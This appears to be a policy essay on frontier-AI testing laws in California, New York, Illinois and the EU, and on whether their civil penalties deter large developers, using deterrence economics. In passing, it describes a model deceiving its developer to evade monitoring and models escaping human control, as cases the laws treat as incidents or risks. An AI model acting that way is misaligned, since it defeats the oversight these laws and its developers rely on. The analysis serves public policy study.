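# Whether civil penalties in AI testing laws can deter the largest developers

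## The testing laws and the penalties they carry

Between June 2024 and July 2026, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois adopted laws that require the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to assess whether their models could cause a disaster. Breaking one of the state laws carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation, depending on the state and on whether the developer has broken the law before. In the EU, the fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide yearly revenue. These companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year and are racing to release better models, so it is far from clear that such penalties would change what they do.

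California was the first state to act. Its governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

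The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

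A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

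### What the state laws require

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company before outsiders have access.

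SB 53 leaves the content under each heading almost entirely to the developer. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the law then requires it to follow them. The law sets no test that a model must pass and no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

Penalizing a company for breaking its own promises gives it some reason to keep them, but also some reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework promises that outside biologists will spend two weeks trying to get each new model to help with a weapon. If the company releases a model after only three days of this testing, it has broken SB 53. A rival whose framework promises only to consider outside testing case by case can release a model with none and has probably broken nothing, provided that its framework still covers the ten topics. A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material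 change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no official has to approve the new version.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a Californian framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. This may make it slightly easier for New York's attorney general to challenge a vague framework.

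Large frontier developers also have reporting duties beyond the framework. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents are defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model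 deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and send one to the attorney general. The audit concerns compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass it easily. But an attorney general with no other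 way of learning that a company had skipped its own tests might find out from the report.

Unlike Illinois, New York does not require an audit, though accounts of the RAISE Act disagree on this. S. 8828 repealed the Act's earlier text and replaced it with one that requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to report how far they were involved with a given model. A developer that involved no third parties could report that. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York.

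### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. It applies to "providers", meaning developers who put a model on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold for such models as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

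Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act. A provider may show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. If it follows neither a code nor a European standard, it must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies by other adequate means. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty to test by leaving testing out of its own policy, although what counts as adequate testing is very much open to dispute.

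### Civil penalties and other sanctions

To collect a civil penalty, the state must prove that a company broke the statute, but not that anyone was hurt. It can penalize a company just for failing to post a required framework on its website.

The caps on civil penalties do not limit damages, which are compensation that a court awards to victims based on the harm they suffered. All three state laws preserve rights and remedies under other law, so if a model contributed to a disaster, victims could still bring ordinary claims such as negligence.

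An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court and faces further penalties. SB 53 provides for injunctions only when an employee responsible for assessing safety risks suffers retaliation for reporting a danger. The employee can ask a court for an injunction, and can recover legal fees if the suit succeeds.

A criminal fine follows a conviction, which requires a prosecution and proof beyond reasonable doubt. None of the three state laws creates a crime.

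Like a civil penalty, a fine under the EU AI Act goes into public funds. But an American attorney general must win a lawsuit to obtain a civil penalty, while the European Commission can impose a fine without going to court first. A company that objects can then challenge the fine in court.

The table lists the penalty clauses of the three state laws alongside Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which governs fines for providers of general-purpose models.

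| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Punishable breaches | Failing to publish or send a compliant document; a materially false or misleading statement; failing to report a critical safety incident; failing to comply with one's own framework | The same four | The same four, and failing to have the yearly audit | Infringing the Act's rules; failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly; failing to carry out a requested measure; denying access for an evaluation |
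| Maximum, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum, later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | The same |
| Separate daily penalty | None | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | None |
| Who may sue or fine | Attorney General only | Attorney General; a state office levies the daily penalty | Attorney General; a state agency levies the daily penalty | European Commission |
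| Private suits | No general bar, but only the Attorney General can recover the penalty; whistleblowers may sue over retaliation | The Act creates no private right to sue | The Act creates no private right to sue | No clause on private suits |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements, transparency reports and incident reports: 1 January 2027. Framework and audit: 1 January 2028 | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |

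The disclosure statement in the table is a short filing that names the developer, its main owners and its contact persons, and it has little to do with testing.

### What the state clauses leave open

The state figures are maximums. All three laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but none gives a scale, so a court could order far less. New York's amendment lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California lowered its maximum from $10 million during the passage of SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis.

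A harder problem is that none of the laws defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer skips a test that its framework requires and then offers the model to the public for 90 days. That might be one violation, or 90, or one for each commitment in the framework that depended on the test. The New York and Illinois clauses on disclosure statements count violations by the day. This is weak evidence that legislators intended something less than a daily penalty in the main clauses, since they could have used the same wording there. It is also unclear when the $3 million ceiling begins to apply. A "subsequent" violation could be the second breach in the same lawsuit, or only a breach after a court has penalised the company.

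The Illinois penalty clause takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. The Act's text leaves unclear whether the attorney general could seek a penalty during 2027 from a company that broke a framework it had published to comply with California law.

### Fines under Article 101

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (revenue) in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for every company with a turnover above €500 million, which is close to the revenue that makes a developer "large" under the American laws.

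The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine. The first is breaking the Act's own rules, for example by failing to evaluate a model with systemic risk. The other three obstruct the Commission's supervision. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for documents or information, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It can also be fined for refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission may evaluate the model through its programming interface or even its source code, and may use independent experts. Finally, a provider can be fined for failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, which can go as far as withdrawing the model from the market. The three state laws give officials no comparable power to test a model themselves.

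The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence means roughly that the company failed to take reasonable care, so an honest mistake by a careful company is not enough. The state penalty clauses contain no such general requirement. In California, a company that broke its framework despite reasonable efforts has still broken the law, though its efforts may persuade a court that the violation was not severe. The state laws accept good faith as an excuse only for misleading statements.

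The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount, as well as whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate and any commitments the provider has made, either to the Commission directly or under a code of practice. Article 99, which governs most of the other fines in the Act, has a longer list of factors, which includes the money a company gained, or the losses it avoided, by breaking the rules. Article 101 does not list this factor, but it requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". That allows the Commission to consider such gains but does not clearly oblige it to.

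Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then appeal the fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under Article 101 for the first year. In July 2026, days before that year ended, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. Its main change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Article 101 did not change. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages, and Article 101 is not marked. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional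 provisions* still excludes Article 101 from the August 2025 start and leaves it under the Act's general date, so the Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Commission guidance.

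## What the economics of deterrence says about the size of a fine

The modern economic theory of fines starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this assumption, even a company that would never think of itself as a lawbreaker may skip a safety test if it expects skipping to be more profitable.

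Let g be what a company gains from a breach, p the sanction probability (the chance that the state discovers, proves and punishes the breach) and f the fine. The expected sanction is p × f. A company that cares only about its average profit complies if p × f is greater than g, and otherwise it doesn't.

Suppose a developer could release a model a month early by skipping a test that its framework requires, and the extra month is worth $20 million. If the fine is $100 million, the developer does better to run the test as long as the probability of being fined is above 20%, the break-even probability. If the fine is $10 million, the developer would release early even if it were certain to be fined, because it would still come out $10 million ahead. A cap on the fine therefore limits which breaches the fine can deter, however good the enforcement is.

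The sanction probability is also easy to overestimate, because the state must succeed at several steps. If an attorney general has a 40% chance of hearing about the skipped test and then a 50% chance of winning the case, p is only 20%. Settlements weaken the threat further because, as *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) points out, a defendant settles when it expects to lose less that way than at trial. The state can offset this by raising the fine that would follow a trial, but only up to the statutory maximum.

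### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

Becker's condition shows what a company will do, but not how large the fine should be. The standard answer is that the fine should equal the harm divided by the sanction probability:

f = h / p

Here h is the harm that the breach does to other people. Polinsky and Shavell derive the formula by supposing that companies gain different amounts, g, from the same breach. A breach adds g to society's total and subtracts h, so it benefits society only if g exceeds h. A company commits the breach if g exceeds p × f. If the state sets p × f equal to h, companies therefore commit only the breaches that benefit society. When a breach only creates a risk, h is the expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.

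Take a skipped test that saves a developer $2 million and imposes an expected harm of $10 million on the public, with a sanction probability of 25%. The formula gives a fine of $40 million. A fine meant only to remove the gain would be $8 million, since a quarter of $8 million is $2 million. (Confiscating the $2 million itself would not be enough. The developer would expect to pay $500,000 and come out $1.5 million ahead.)

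Either the $40 million fine or one slightly above $8 million would deter this developer. But if officials have misjudged the gain and it is really $6 million, the smaller fine fails because the expected sanction is only about $2 million, while the $40 million fine still works. Officials who base the fine on harm therefore don't need to know how much the company saved.

Now suppose the gain is $15 million. The $40 million fine no longer deters the breach, and under the theory this is a good result, because the company gains more than the public loses. Polinsky and Shavell note that some economists object to counting a wrongdoer's gains as a benefit to society. The objection has some force here, because much of what a developer gains by releasing a month early may be customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, which is not a gain to society as a whole. If so, the fine should at least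 be large enough to remove the gain, even when the harm-based formula gives a smaller number.

Nobody can measure the expected harm of a skipped test with much confidence, which makes it hard to base AI penalties on harm. But we can still work out how much expected harm a given penalty would match. The state laws count property damage as catastrophic once it passes $1 billion. If skipping a test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million, which is California's maximum for one violation. So $1 million would be the right fine if the state punished every such breach. If it punished only 25% of them, the right fine would be $4 million, and for a possible disaster of $100 billion it would be $400 million. The 1-in-1,000 chance is an assumption, but it would have to be 400 times smaller for $1 million to be enough in the last case.

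### Prices and sanctions

A payment to the state can be thought of as either a charge for something that people may do if they pay, like a parking fee, or a punishment for something that they may not do, like a fine for parking in front of a fire station. The legal economist Robert Cooter called the charge a price and the punishment a sanction.

Officials must know the harm to set a good price, because a price that is too high stops useful activity and one that is too low permits too much damage. For a good sanction, they must know what conduct to require, and the amount matters less as long as it is large enough. Polinsky and Shavell show this for fault-based fines, which fall only on people who fail to meet a standard. If the standard is right and courts make no mistakes, a fine far above the harm changes nothing, because everyone complies and nobody pays it.

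A sanction also makes a company's costs jump at the point of violation. A company whose framework promises 14 days of outside testing may owe the full penalty if it stops after 13. If the penalty is large, the company will run the last day of tests even if it can only roughly estimate the amount.

The penalties in the state testing laws are written as sanctions. The laws forbid a developer to break its framework, and New York and Illinois raise the maximum fine for later violations, which would make little sense if the fine were a price. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if the expected fine already equals the harm, charging repeat offenders more deters them too much. A higher fine for them can help only where the ordinary fine deters too little. But a company can treat a sanction as a price if it is small enough. If dropping a test is worth $20 million to a company and the penalty is at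 most $1 million, its finance department may reasonably see the penalty as a fee for early release.

### High fines and rare detection

A fine of $10 million that a company has a 50% chance of paying produces the same expected sanction as a fine of $100 million with a 5% chance. The second costs the state much less because it needs fewer investigators and trials. So if companies care only about the expected sanction, the state can always save money by raising the fine and looking for fewer breaches, until the fine equals everything the company owns. Polinsky and Shavell add that the state should then accept slightly too little deterrence, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it is worth.

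Hardly anyone proposes to run a legal system this way, partly because the penalties would not be proportionate. If a late report and a concealed weapons test would each bankrupt a company, a company that has missed the reporting deadline has little more to lose by concealing the test. Fines should therefore rise with the seriousness of the breach, so most must be below the maximum. Severe punishment may also make a sanction less likely. Becker notes that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, and Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that offenders put more effort into avoiding detection. Doubling a fine may therefore less than double the expected sanction.

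Court errors are another reason for a larger fine. Clearing a guilty company weakens deterrence, and so does penalizing an innocent one, because it makes compliance less valuable. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the deterrent effect of a fine shrinks by the sum of the two error rates. If courts clear 20% of the guilty companies that come before them and penalize 10% of the innocent ones, a fine has only 70% of its normal effect. The $40 million fine in the earlier example would then have to be about $57 million.

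Raising the fine to make up for enforcement mistakes also makes each wrongful fine more harmful, and the enforcer may not bear that harm. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm, such as a lender, that checks whether applicants have faked their information. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. An attorney general with a small budget could also be tempted to rely on large fines and investigate little.

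A company's attitude to risk also affects how well a larger fine deters it. Becker showed that if offenders dislike risk, raising the fine by 10% deters them more than raising the probability of a sanction by 10%, and that the reverse is true if they like risk. A large company with many shareholders may be close to risk-neutral. A developer whose executives have risked the whole company to be first may like risk, in which case more inspections could deter it more than a bigger fine. Deterrence depends on how likely executives think a sanction is, and they have little evidence for judging that under a statute less than a year old.

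### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The formula stops working when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. This person will take only as much care as if they could owe $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. The same is true of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

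Suppose an AI model could do $500 billion of harm, its developer can pay at most $100 billion, and the chance of holding the developer responsible is 50%. The formula gives a fine of $1 trillion, but the developer's expected sanction is at most $50 billion, a tenth of the harm. That maximum would be the same if the harm were $5 trillion. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point in Noema with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster was even larger.

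Punishing the dangerous act instead of the disaster helps a great deal, because a much smaller fine is enough to deter. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, with a 10% chance that the tank bursts and does $10 million of harm. If the state always catches the company, it can deter the company with a fine of $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it bursts. A company with only $2 million could pay the $1 million fine but not the $10 million one. Similarly, if skipping a test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of the $500 billion disaster, the expected harm is $500 million. If the chance of being sanctioned is 25%, the right fine for skipping the test is $2 billion. This is an enormous fine, but a company with $100 billion could pay it.

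The cap on fines is the obstacle to deterring a breach of the testing laws. The size of the possible disaster is not an obstacle, because these laws already punish the breach itself.

A clear standard of conduct also gives companies more reason to take care when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. Suppose a company with $200 million could do $1 billion of harm, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society, since it prevents $10 million of harm on average. If the company must pay for any accident, it expects to pay $4 million without the precaution and $5 million with it ($3 million for the precaution and a 1% chance of losing everything), so it doesn't take the precaution. If it must pay only when it has failed to take the precaution, it will take it, because it then pays only $3 million. Shavell proves more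 generally that under a negligence rule, companies start taking proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for deciding whether the state should set rules in advance or rely on liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would actually face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic AI risks, two of these strongly favour rules, because a developer might be unable to pay and victims might never be able to prove that a particular model had helped someone to make a weapon. The knowledge factor favours liability, because developers understand their own models better than officials do.

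Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that officials usually check compliance with regulations whether or not harm has occurred, while a negligence case begins only after an accident. The negligence rule is therefore cheaper to enforce. But the saving is modest when there are only a few companies to check, and waiting for an accident is a poor plan when the first one could be catastrophic.

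A state can use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators' ignorance weakens regulation and companies' limited assets weaken liability. Under regulation alone, a developer that passes every required test pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may release more models, or riskier ones, than it would if it also had to pay damages.

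Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap, since an insurer with more assets than the developer would charge it for the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers can't, the requirement weakens the incentive to take care, because a company pays the same premium however careful it is.

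### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for any company to compensate. To deter them, Weil wants courts to make developers pay earlier, when victims sue over a smaller accident of a related kind. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation in order to punish or deter.

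Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, which the developer will never really pay for. Suppose the model also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $5 million accident that shows the same weakness, such as a failed attempt to escape human control. If the small accident happens, the court orders the developer to pay $5 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. Before release, the developer therefore faces a 10% chance of paying $1.005 billion, or $100.5 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the small accident and the catastrophe together. Weil explains this calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

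This idea uses the same arithmetic as the optimal fine and needs the same unmeasurable number, the chance of catastrophe. If the court had put that chance at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have been $10 billion. American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, explains that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk by Weil, the proposal now includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

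Some catastrophes might come without a smaller accident first, leaving no earlier case in which to award the damages. Weil acknowledges this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, and also acknowledges that courts could not sensibly hold one developer liable for the harm that follows when its release pushes rivals to hurry. Even so, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The possibility of a catastrophe without warning seems to me the better argument in this dispute, and it favours rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

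### Who inside the company feels the fine

Executives and employees make a company's decisions, but its shareholders pay the fine. An executive who owns 1% of a company loses about $10,000 when it pays a $1 million penalty, and may earn far more than that from a successful release. The executive may also have left the company by the time a court imposes the penalty.

In the simplest theory this doesn't matter. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company facing a fine set at the right level has an incentive to control its staff, by monitoring them, tying their pay to compliance or dismissing them. It may not matter whether the state fines the company or the employee, because the company can reimburse an employee who is fined, or cut the employee's pay if the company is fined.

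The theory fails when the person responsible cannot pay enough. The worst a company can usually do to an employee is take away their job and some money. If falsifying a test result would make an engineer's shares worth millions, the threat of dismissal may be too weak, however large the fine on the company. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a prison sentence for the individual can then add deterrence, even if the company can pay the whole fine. The company cannot serve that sentence for the employee. A fine, however, should fall on the company, because if the employee is fined and cannot pay in full, both escape part of the cost.

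Personal liability also helps when the company could not pay. Shavell's 1986 article lists criminal liability among the remedies for this, though he notes that it is costly for society to impose. Personal liability makes less difference where the chief executive owns a large part of the company and so already loses money when it is fined. Another drawback is that an executive who could go to prison for knowingly releasing a dangerous model has a reason to avoid finding out whether a model is dangerous.

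### How large fines can discourage testing

Companies can have the same reason not to learn about their employees' violations. Polinsky and Shavell describe work by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, published in 1994, on companies that become liable because they discovered and reported such violations. A company in that position may be better off not looking for them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some team at a developer has skipped a required test. If the developer never checks, the state has a 5% chance of finding out about a skipped test, so the developer's expected fine is 1% of the maximum. If the developer starts an internal audit, staff become more careful and the chance of a skipped test falls to 10%. But the audit leaves written records, which raise the state's chance of finding out to 50%. The expected fine is now 5% of the maximum, five times what it was without the audit,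 even though the audit halved the chance of a skipped test.

A larger fine makes this worse. With a maximum of $1 million, the audit adds $40,000 to the expected fines, and a developer might accept that for the sake of safer models. With a maximum of $1 billion, the audit adds $40 million.

Larger fines also give a developer more reason to promise less in its framework. Suppose a developer is considering promising an additional test, and there is a 2% chance that it will fail to run the test properly and a 50% chance that the state would then penalize it. The promise costs 1% of the fine on average, or $10,000 with a $1 million fine and $10 million with a $1 billion fine. The developer can avoid this cost by leaving out the promise and still run the test, but it then has less reason to run it, since a bad result may oblige it to add safeguards and must go into its transparency report.

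The case against large fines is partly that they are harsh on companies, but also that they could undermine the state laws, which exist largely to make developers test their models and tell the public what they find. A careful developer with a detailed framework would run the greatest legal risk, so developers might write vaguer frameworks and run fewer tests. Small fines would do less to make developers keep their promises, but would also be less likely to discourage them from making any.

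This is a good argument against greatly increasing the existing penalties without changing anything else, but a weaker one against large fines in general, because the state can charge much less for a violation that a company reports itself. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average. If offenders who report themselves pay $99 instead, they will do so, and deterrence hardly falls.

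In the audit example, the same discount makes the large fine a reason to audit. With a maximum fine of $1 billion and a 5% chance of discovery, a developer that never checks expects to pay $50 million for each skipped test. Suppose the state charges $49 million to a developer that finds a skipped test and reports it. Because the audit halves the number of skipped tests, a developer that audits and reports expects to pay $4.9 million in all, compared with $10 million for one that never checks and $50 million for one that audits and hides what it finds.

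With a maximum of $1 million, the same discount would make the audit worth about $5,000, because a discount on a small fine can't be worth much. The state laws also set the same maximum for a false statement as for a broken promise. They contain no fixed discount for companies that report their own breaches, though a court could treat a self-reported breach as less severe. Even a generous discount would not protect a company from lawsuits by victims or from bad publicity, so some developers would still prefer not to look for breaches.

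Discounts for self-reporting don't discourage vague promises, since a company that has promised little has little to report. To address that, the law needs to require certain tests of every developer, whatever its framework contains. A developer then gains nothing by deleting those tests from its framework. The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models partly does this.

Requiring minimum content again depends on what regulators know. They may require the wrong tests or outdated ones, and they will tend to require what they can check. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory that must install a smoke scrubber. An inspector can easily see whether the scrubber is there, but not whether the factory cleans it properly, so the factory has too little reason to clean it. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that outside testers had two weeks with a model, but would find it much harder to tell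 whether the developer gave them the access and help they needed to find problems.

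## Penalties compared with developers' revenues and with what a breach saves

A fine that is tiny compared with a company's revenue can still deter some breaches, because deterrence depends on how much the company gains by breaking the law. Critics of the state laws often compare the penalties with the size of the companies. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* suggests that $1 million per violation may be trivial next to the revenues and market values of the companies that SB 53 covers, and it is certainly small next to their revenues.

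### The penalties in minutes and days of revenue

The table uses each company's revenue from July to September 2026. Annualised revenue here is that quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million | 3% of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $127.6 billion | 1 minute | 3 minutes | $15.3 billion |
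| Meta | $64.6 billion | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | $7.8 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | 8 minutes | 23 minutes | $2.0 billion |
| SpaceX | $14.6 billion | 9 minutes | 27 minutes | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | 13 minutes | 40 minutes | $1.2 billion |

The last column is about eleven days' revenue for every company, since 3% of a year is eleven days.

Meta (2026) published its figure in its quarterly results, and Alphabet's comes from the earnings report summarised in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its revenue in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's figure is less certain because The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on a person familiar with what the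 company told investors. OpenAI was also earning more by the end of the quarter than its average for the quarter suggests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged over two months. At that rate OpenAI earns $1 million in ten and a half minutes, and 3% of its annual revenue is $1.5 billion.

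SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) gives the company's total revenue, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives $7.6 billion for AI alone. If the EU could count only AI revenue, the maximum fine would be about $900 million instead of $1.8 billion.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act also bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which matters a lot for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If its fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the third quarter and that of the first quarter of 2026, 3% of its 2025 revenue was between about $120 million and $220 million. That is the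 most Anthropic could be fined in a decision made in 2026, if the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision.

For a decision made in 2027, the Commission would base the maximum fine on 2026 revenue. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Even if revenue doesn't grow in the last quarter, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion. Delaying the decision by a few months could therefore make the maximum fine for the same breach at least seven times larger.

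A turnover fine also takes a larger share of profit from a company with a lower profit margin. Alphabet's operating margin was 32% in the third quarter, so a fine of 3% of revenue would take about 9% of a year's operating profit. Anthropic's margin was 15% before stock-based pay and some charitable charges, so the same fine would take a fifth of its profit on this measure. Anthropic could still pay, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

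### What a breach saves

Suppose a developer would have to spend $200,000 of staff time to prepare a document that SB 53 requires, and the fine for leaving it out is $1 million. Skipping the document saves money on average only if the chance of a fine is below 20%. Alphabet takes in $1 million of revenue in about a minute, but if the chance of a fine were 30%, it would still lose money on average by skipping the document, because it would save $200,000 and expect to pay $300,000.

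Suppose a developer with annualised revenue of $50 billion skips a promised week of testing and releases its new model a week early. The developer earns about $962 million in a normal week, so if the new model raises revenue by 10%, the extra week is worth $96 million. A single $1 million fine can't deter this breach, because the developer would still gain $95 million even if it were certain to pay. A fine of $1.5 billion would deter it if the chance of being fined were above about 6%.

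This estimate assumes that the new model raises revenue by 10% and that all of the extra revenue is gain. Some of that revenue would have to pay for the computing power needed to serve more customers. If the developer kept only 15% of it, like Anthropic's adjusted margin, the week would be worth $14 million. If the model also raised revenue by only 1%, the gain would be $1.4 million, still more than California's maximum penalty. At that margin, a $1 million penalty would be enough only if the new model raised revenue by less than 0.7% and the developer were certain of being fined.

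Anthropic's growth gives a rough check on the $96 million. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $415 million for each of the 13 weeks. So if the causes of this growth had all come a week later, Anthropic would have earned about $415 million less in the third quarter. Much of the growth would surely have happened without any new model, but if even 25% of it depended on release dates, a week's delay would have cost about $104 million.

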